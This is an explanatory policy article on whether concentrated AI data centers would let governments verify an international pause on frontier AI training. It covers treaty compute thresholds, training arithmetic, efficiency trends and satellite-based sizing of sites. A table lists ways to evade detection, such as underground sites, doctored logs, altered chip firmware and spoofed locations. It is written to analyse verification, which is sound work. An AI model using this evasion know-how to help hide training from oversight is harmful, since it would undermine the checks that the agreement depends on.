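# Large data centers and the verification of an AI pause

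## The argument and what it would have to show

An AI pause is an agreed halt to training AI models above a stated size or capability. People who fear that developers will build systems nobody can control have proposed several forms of pause, all of which would require a way for one government to know that another had stopped. Verification depends largely on hardware, because developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, need thousands of specialized chips working together. An enormous number of these chips already exist. Some observers regard them as an obstacle to a pause, because their owners could resume training at any time. Others reply that most of the chips are in a limited number of large buildings that use a lot of power, so a halt would be easier to check than if the chips were scattered across offices and basements.

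### Training, inference and how to count them

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers its behavior depends on. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks, without changing its weights. The same chips can do both.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes total FLOP, a rough proxy for what a model can do, from operations per second, which measure what a set of chips could train in a given time. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion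 16-bit operations a second. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. Some regulatory proposals single out clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text with numbers in it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose position, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it, is that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In their draft the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body coordinates the checking. The main limits are these:

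| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a finished model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Holding a chip cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a monitored site |

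Further training of a finished model, called fine-tuning or post-training, has its own, lower limit because developers have already released the weights of many strong models to the public. Nobody can recall those copies, but a government can try to stop people from improving them much.

The ban on new models applies to training runs smaller than those developers were already doing in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI counts about 30 models above 10^25, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit computation as a proxy and leave a safety margin. That margin shrinks as researchers find methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise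 the cap regularly. The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research into such methods.

The cluster limit is based on cost and computing speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would take impractically long. The limit originally covered only computing power; MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends it to memory.

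The same arithmetic is less reassuring for larger collections of chips. A thousand H100s would need about twelve days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a site with 100,000 would, in principle, need less than three hours.

### Obstacle or advantage

Scher and colleagues raise the obstacle view as an objection to their own plan. They are concerned about breakout time, the time a party that abandons a pause needs to finish a forbidden training run. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild, but it might need very little time if the chips were still in place. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning in order to keep today's models in use, and they hope strong verification and a readiness to enforce the rules will make up for it.

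Growth in computing power makes the problem worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company whose computing power doubles every six months. If the company waits a year, it needs only one eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would have needed at first, to reproduce the research path it would have followed at full speed. Gan treats this as an opportunity, since the company can use the rest for safety research. A government planning to break a pause would gain the same advantage by waiting. The MIRI draft therefore lets the coalition's council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

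Another, simpler worry is scale. A Scientific American caption to a photograph of a data center described the massive infrastructure behind frontier AI as a complication for anyone trying to monitor or enforce a slowdown.

The reply starts from the same facts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for checking AI development through its computing power. Frontier training requires computing power, which takes up physical space and resources that others can detect. Governments can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is also measurable and concentrated. The Board's evidence for concentration is that few companies have the necessary resources and that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. These facts make it easier to count new chips as they leave the factory, but they do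 not establish that the chips end up in few places.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, as a positive vision rather than a prediction. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecasters estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. This estimate comes from people who favor an agreement. Even if it is right, Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not the percentage. If the world held ten million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1 percent would be 100,000 of them.

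The two views also conflict less than they seem to. A short breakout time matters once a government decides to cheat or withdraw, while concentration mainly helps others notice. A visible data center can restart as quickly as a hidden one. Concentration helps a little with the restart, since other states could disable a few large sites more easily than many small ones, but doing so would require sabotage or force, and a government might reasonably doubt that its rival would go that far.

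### Five premises

Large data centers would make a pause verifiable only if all of the following conditions were true, and each condition needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The training that a pause would stop needs large sites. The evidence is the record of how much computation past models took, together with the arithmetic that turns chips into days. Much depends on the cap. A halt that covers only the very largest runs concerns a handful of huge buildings, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP is within reach of a thousand chips and a patient owner.

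2. Other states can find such sites and estimate their size from outside. Satellite images and heat signatures bear on this, and so does IT power, the electricity that computing equipment draws, leaving out cooling and other overhead. Scher and colleagues think that sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of 10,000. At 1,000 they are unsure, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. These are informed guesses rather than the results of a test.

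3. Inspectors can check what a known site computes. The name for this is workload verification, and it has to work without exposing the owner's secrets. A photograph of the roof is no use here. What counts is whether engineers can tell forbidden from permitted work by measuring power and network traffic, reading logs on the chips, or running a declared job a second time to see whether the result matches.

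4. Chips outside the known sites are too few or too scattered to matter, or someone can find them. A declared site is one that its government or owner has reported to the verifying body; an undeclared site holds AI chips that should have been reported and were not. Production and sales figures bear on how many chips could be missing. A chip registry, which records who holds each chip and where, would narrow the gap, as would location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Whether scattered chips are harmless is a question for experiments on distributed training, in which developers train one model on chips in several separate places. Each self-contained group of chips in such a run is a node.

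5. The evidence comes early enough, and is firm enough, for rivals to act on it. Here the comparison is between breakout time and the time it takes to notice a violation, agree on what it was and respond. Past arms control agreements offer some guidance. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets the bar high in a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes: several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had done so.

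Some of these premises can fail without undermining the rest. For example, governments can still agree to switch off a known site if inspectors cannot tell what it is computing. But finding every large site gives little assurance if dangerous training turns out to be possible at a small one.

### Three kinds of pause, and pacing

How much anyone has to verify depends on what the pause allows. A pause is easiest to check if the sites shut down completely. Inspectors confirm that the chips have no power and keep checking that they stay off. An idle data center should also be recognizable from outside, because it uses little electricity and gives off little heat. The drawback is the loss of every service those chips provided. The MIRI draft keeps shutdown as a fallback for any site where the technical body cannot otherwise rule out forbidden work.

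In an inference-only pause, sites may keep serving existing models but may not train. Gan lists a version of this among the rules in the study and notes that an enforcer would have to observe that no computing power goes into training or improving models. Power draw alone may not show this, since a busy site uses a great deal of electricity whether it is training models or serving them. One option in the MIRI draft is to restrict the data connections between chips. Developers normally rely on very fast links for training, so slower links could still allow inference while making a large training run hard.

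A capped pause lets sites train up to a limit. Inspectors have to measure how much training took place and detect whether an owner has split one forbidden run into several permitted ones. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run in the monitored range would hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors would approve only techniques on an agreed list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during the run. Gan describes another variant, in which companies stop capability research and move the freed computing power to safety research. That would be harder still to police, because inspectors would have to judge what the research is for.

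A pause that allows inference to continue leaves existing models in use. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one; a pause suspends only the second. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would have to control inference too if developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use or substantially automate AI research, and they expect those controls to be more invasive. The case that large sites aid verification is therefore strongest if the pause begins before developers have trained such a model.

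Pacing, a different policy, means slowing the improvement of frontier models without halting training. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed this policy in September 2026. Gan uses the term more broadly and counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing, but the checks needed for a pause have little in common with those needed for a slowdown. Among the rules that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, one requires companies to do their research with models nine months old. Another reserves 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A third caps the risk of catastrophe at, for example, 1 percent per company per month. Depending on the rule, an enforcer would need to know which model the researchers use, how a company classifies its computing, or how dangerous outside assessors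 think its systems are. None of this can be seen from outside a data center, so the visibility of large data centers helps much less with verifying pacing than with verifying a pause.

### Ten methods in three groups

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs and sorts them by whose cooperation each one needs. It also gives a way around each method.

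| Group | Methods | Ways around them |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means, which a state can use alone | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, waste heat pumped into water, small and secretive staffs, a data center inside a power plant, older or locally made chips, shell companies |
| Access-dependent methods, which need the suspected state's consent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Concealed hardware, doctored logs, secret production, hidden code, work moved to an organization not registered as a developer |
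| Hardware-dependent methods, which need rules for chip makers | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Altered chips or firmware, false location signals, sophisticated distributed training |

"National technical means" is an old arms control term for a state's own ways of monitoring another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Scher and colleagues use it in roughly that sense. Wasil and colleagues broaden it to include whistleblowers and bank records, which can make the category look stronger than a satellite program alone would be.

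The groups also differ in how soon they could be ready. States have used satellites and customs records for decades. Inspectors could visit data centers under an agreement, but to detect a forbidden training run they would probably need chips that keep activity logs. Location tracking and automatic reporting require new designs or retrofits, and many chips already in circulation have neither feature.

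Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will cover one another's gaps, though they did not try to measure how often any method would succeed. Their approach works only where the gaps differ. A data center inside a power plant might escape energy monitoring and also be hard to pick out in a heat image. Detection would then depend on customs records, bank transfers and a staff member willing to talk.

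## Whether dangerous training needs a large data center

Frontier developers train their models in very large buildings, but they might do so for convenience. The first premise of the argument is true only if the training runs that a pause forbids are impractical in a small building and remain so for as long as the pause lasts.

### Why developers put their chips together

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, groups of chips process different portions of the data and calculate gradients, which are proposed changes to every weight that would make the model predict better. The groups must exchange and average their gradients and update the weights before they begin the next step, so a slow connection between them leaves expensive chips idle.

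Training a large model involves exchanging a lot of data. Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, so one full set of gradients takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Modern data centers normally have connections of 400 gigabits a second or more, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A 400-gigabit connection would carry the gradients in about 16 seconds, while a household connection of 100 megabits a second would take 18 hours. Distributed training methods greatly reduce the amount of data exchanged, with some loss of efficiency.

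Operators pack AI chips densely to keep the links between them short and fast. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Building one large site instead of several also means seeking regulatory approval only once.

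Repairs are another reason to train at a single site. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour. Rahman notes that one crew can maintain everything at a single site, and that chips with shared memory recover more easily from faults, so developers can save backup copies of the model less often.

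All of these reasons concern cost and speed. In its explainer, Epoch AI's best guess was that developers would keep training at single sites for the next two years because those sites were growing fast enough, though it considered this far from certain. Using several sites can make it easier to find spare electricity. A developer trying to avoid detection would have a stronger reason to accept the added difficulty of training across several sites.

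### The largest sites and their owners

The database that Epoch AI maintains covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. These are the five largest:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
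| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking of the largest data centers changes quickly. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

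The five sites in the table have 28 percent of the IT power in the database, and each has a different owner. Few other companies could afford to build one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and might spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, though not all of that goes to AI data centers. The owner is often not the AI developer. For example, Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, so an inspector may have to deal with both companies.

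Electricity limits how many countries could host many large AI data centers. Epoch AI expected those in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average power generation in the United States, 2.5 percent in China, 25 percent in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. Smaller countries could still support one or two sites of a gigawatt each. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. China has enough electricity but fewer chips than the United States. Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia covered by a report in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

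The world's AI chips are more spread out than the table suggests. In late 2025, the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI tracked held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered, or around 15 percent. The database has grown since, but it leaves out most American sites planned for less than about 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that these can add up to a significant amount of power. Plan A estimates that 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers, but this can be true only if "large" includes many sites much smaller than the biggest ones.

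### From operations to megawatts

The number of chips a training run needs depends on the run's size, the chips' speed, and how long they run. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, but it does fewer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the maximum they reach is called utilization. If utilization is 40 percent, each H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.1×10^21 in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 32,500 H100s.

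Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* lists that data center as having 151,000 H100-equivalents on 133 MW of IT power, or 0.88 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the run needs about 29 MW. The table applies the same assumptions to other runs and legal thresholds. The figures for the laws, GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from Rahman, and the figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI.

| Run or threshold | FLOP | H100-equivalents for 90 days | IT power (MW) |
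|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's ban on new models | 10^24 | 325 | 0.3 |
| EU AI Act, safety evaluations | 10^25 | 3,250 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 6,800 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 | 21,400 | 19 |
| California's SB 53, transparency rules | 10^26 | 32,500 | 29 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 162,000 | 143 |

The estimates are reasonably close to the number of chips developers used. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 older A100 chips, equivalent to about 7,600 H100s. xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the table's estimate, so the company either trained for longer than 90 days or got more computation from each chip.

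Different assumptions would change the result moderately. The 10^26 run needs 26 MW at Abilene's ratio of chips to power and 41 MW at New Carlisle's. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so they could need half as many chips.

A 29 MW site would cost more than $1 billion at Epoch AI's typical rate. But it would need only about 200 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and it would be less than a third of the size at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking American data centers. From the road, it could look like any other data center. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 at a smaller site, if the estimate that training took fewer than 10^26 operations is right.

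The largest training runs would need a site too big to pass off as an ordinary building. Epoch AI calculates that if training keeps growing fivefold a year, the biggest run two years after its late-2025 estimate could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At the Eagle Mountain ratio, they would draw about 2,200 MW, more than any site has today.

Developers also use large data centers for experiments and for serving customers, and Epoch AI points out that one data center can run many jobs at once, so the existence of gigawatt sites does not prove that training needs them. A forbidden run could also take place alongside other work at a known site, so finding the site would offer no protection without some way to check the work inside. A 10^26 run spread over 90 days would occupy about 2 percent of Colossus 2, and the whole site could finish it in two days.

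### The falling requirement

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If efficiency triples each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.1×10^25 in two years. MIRI assumes that efficiency would grow by 50 percent a year under its proposed restrictions, in which case the same result would take 4.4×10^25 FLOP. The table adds a faster case because *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies.

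| Yearly gain | FLOP for today's 10^26 result after two years | IT power over 90 days (MW) | Years until a 2.5×10^27 run needs under 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4×10^25 | 13 | 4.9 |
| Threefold | 1.1×10^25 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The last column is for a frontier training run, taken to be the size of Grok 4's scaled up by one year of growth. Such a run would need about 715 MW today. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 MW harder to locate, so the column roughly shows how long matching the current frontier would require a large site. At the usual estimate of efficiency gains, that is less than two years.

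That estimate is threefold a year, and the three sources compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly agree on it. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the prices people pay to run models, and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The gain was about threefold a year after restricting the sample to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out cheaper hardware. This measures the cost of using a model rather than training one, so it supports the estimate only indirectly.

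A more serious doubt is whether small runs gain as much as large ones. An earlier estimate found that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing one improvement at a time from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold, and adding others from the literature would bring the total to less than a hundredfold.

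Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the sizes used in 2023, they attribute 88 percent of the progress they can account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Their largest test models had only about 29 million weights, so the extrapolation is very long.

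By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Rahman's source for the threefold figure, used statistical models of published systems and attributed almost none of the gain to changes in how performance scales with size. But systems grew larger and better in the same years, so a statistical fit can't easily separate the two effects. A controlled experiment can, so Gundlach and colleagues deserve more weight on this point, though not on the exact shares.

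In another small-scale experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A developer confined to small clusters might therefore see the compute requirement fall more slowly than threefold a year. But even MIRI's cap is a hundred thousand times higher than 10^19 FLOP, and the same rate may not apply at that scale.

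### Faster progress in 2026

New evidence from OpenAI suggests that these rates may already be out of date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits on perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss.

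The record covers 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own files. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed it for the evaluation organization METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A lower loss can come from better methods or from more computing power, and the chart alone does not show which. Only better methods would reduce the size of the data center needed for a given result. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency gains are a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. But gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this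 account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. The line would then bend sharply before returning to something more normal.

Measurement problems could also explain part of it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data, and Mowshowitz mentions that the company changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score. Two broader indices of capability show no matching bend. On December 5, METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that training became seven times cheaper. Still, none of these objections is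 a reason to expect slower progress than before.

Pretraining also accounts for only part of a model's capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and likewise noted that pretraining loss leaves this stage out.

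In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much later-stage training and other advances contribute to progress. Among open models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or to a world in which later-stage training is the only way left to improve.

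This finding is awkward for a pause, because someone who wants a better model can copy an open one and begin with the later stage. The MIRI draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, but reaching that threshold doesn't require a large site. About 32 H100s could do it in 90 days while drawing 29 kilowatts, much less than a single 72-chip rack uses.

### How much research needs large experiments

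AI now does some of the research that produces efficiency gains. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Whether that could happen during a pause depends partly on whether researchers can find and test such methods without large training runs.

The dependence on scale suggests that they would have trouble. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that this growth, rather than a steady stream of new ideas, drove much of the measured progress. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then invent excellent methods but gain little from them without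 more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise allows that a new method might help developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

Davidson accepts the direction of the argument but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's, and computing power does not grow very much in between. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new model uses 3×10^25 FLOP where the old methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of a little over threefold. If the company tested the new methods at the previous year's scale, the gain would be 2.5-fold. By this reasoning, a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress somewhat but not stop it.

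Some research needs very little computing power. Each of Patel and Han's largest experiments would take about seven hours on one H100, but that was enough to measure the benefit of better data, the larger of their two sources of progress. The MIRI draft would allow runs a thousand times larger without approval or monitoring. A large number of AI agents could run many experiments as small as Patel and Han's, and the agents need only inference, which some forms of pause allow. The agents could not be sure that a method found this way would work at frontier scale, though for data quality it seems a reasonable bet.

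Later-stage training may be an even easier route. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that this stage alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could probably build smarter ones despite a limit on pretraining. This is a judgment by forecasters and not an experimental result, but if it is right, a pause that stops only the largest runs would achieve less.

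### Slower gains and lower thresholds

Supporters of a pause argue that it would also slow the research that reduces the computing power needed for training, and that governments could lower the threshold as methods improve. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets governments change its thresholds after it takes effect. It also restricts research, because they expect models of a fixed size to keep improving otherwise.

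Slower algorithmic progress would help. If efficiency improved by 50 percent a year, a result that now needs 10^26 FLOP would take more than 11 years to come within reach of a 10^24 run, compared with about four years if efficiency tripled annually. The 50 percent figure is an assumption that Rahman chose after corresponding with Scher's team. It allows for a partial failure of the draft's aim, which is to stop algorithmic progress completely. No government has tried to restrict AI research in this way, so the assumption can't be checked against experience. Data centers would also be of little help in enforcing the restrictions, because the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research.

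Without those restrictions, researchers would keep improving methods that nobody was allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues warn that others could steal the methods, or that a company could catch up very quickly once it broke the limit. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP lasted two years while efficiency tripled annually, the first run of that size afterwards would match a run nine times as large using the old methods. They still favor a limit because the delay is valuable in itself and governments might lift the limit only gradually.

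A successful pause creates a further difficulty by making longer training runs worthwhile. When chips and methods improve quickly, a very long run is wasteful because someone who starts later with better equipment will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI in which the longest sensible run equals one divided by the combined growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. This gives a limit of about four and a half months at recent rates, and 740 days at the slower rates Rahman assumes under MIRI's restrictions.

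Someone who spreads a training run over 740 days instead of 90 needs only about an eighth as many chips. A 10^26 run would then take roughly 4,000 H100s and 3.5 MW, and cost about $150 million instead of more than $1 billion. Even the 2.5×10^27 frontier run would need only 87 MW. These smaller sites would be much easier to overlook, although a longer run gives informants and inspectors more time to discover it, and Rahman expects that to push some evaders toward shorter runs.

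Lowering the threshold would keep pace with better methods, but it has a similar drawback. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because frontier development takes thousands of chips, yet their cap forbids runs that need far fewer. A 10^24 FLOP run takes about 325 H100s for 90 days, or 40 for 740 days, and 40 is not far above the draft's registration limit. A building with 40 H100s would draw no more power than a few dozen homes, so enforcement against runs this small depends on knowing where the chips are.

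## Finding and sizing data centers from satellites

The argument's second premise is that other states can find large data centers and estimate their size from outside. Epoch AI already does this with satellite images that anyone can buy, so its results are a rough minimum for what a government could do. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, but under a pause they would be looking for data centers whose owners have a reason to hide them.

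### From a news story to a building

Most of Epoch AI's searches begin with company announcements, news reports, commercial databases or social media rather than satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times but knew only the county. They scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

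Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images. Their pixels are ten meters across, which is fine enough to show when builders clear land and put up a roof. For finer detail, Epoch AI buys commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. At that resolution, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The first is rectangular cooling units with fans on top, either on the roof or around the building. The second is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the building. The third is a nearby substation, which in the United States looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, so only the cables show.

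Permits supply much of the information missing from satellite images. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. The generators can often carry the site's full load, so their capacity helps indicate the site's size, though less reliably at the largest sites. A government with a secret data center would publish neither permits nor announcements, so its rivals would lack most of the leads that Epoch AI depends on.

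### From fans to chips

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the owner has to install enough cooling to remove it. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. To get the IT power, the researchers multiply that capacity by the number of units and divide by a factor that accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.

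One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions.

Estimating the number of chips from a data center's power requires knowing which chips are inside, which a photograph of the roof can't show. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the opening date, using its estimates of who bought which chips and allowing three months between sale and use. For instance, a Microsoft building that opened in spring 2025 probably holds Nvidia's B200. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

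A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers also look for signs that it is running. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving object leaves displaced copies of itself in different colors. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) describes this effect. Spinning fans produce it too. At Meta's Eagle Mountain site, Epoch AI treated cars parked at the entrances and this color effect in the fans as strong evidence that two buildings were in use.

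### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Where the researchers had other evidence of a site's power, the cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. They had adjusted the model to fit those same cases, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on new sites would be. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the prediction, though Epoch AI hasn't seen an error that large in practice.

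Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error. Using several kinds of evidence helps. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

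Amazon's standard data centers are harder to assess from satellite images because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. But an owner who wanted to avoid attention could spread the chips out and accept the extra cost.

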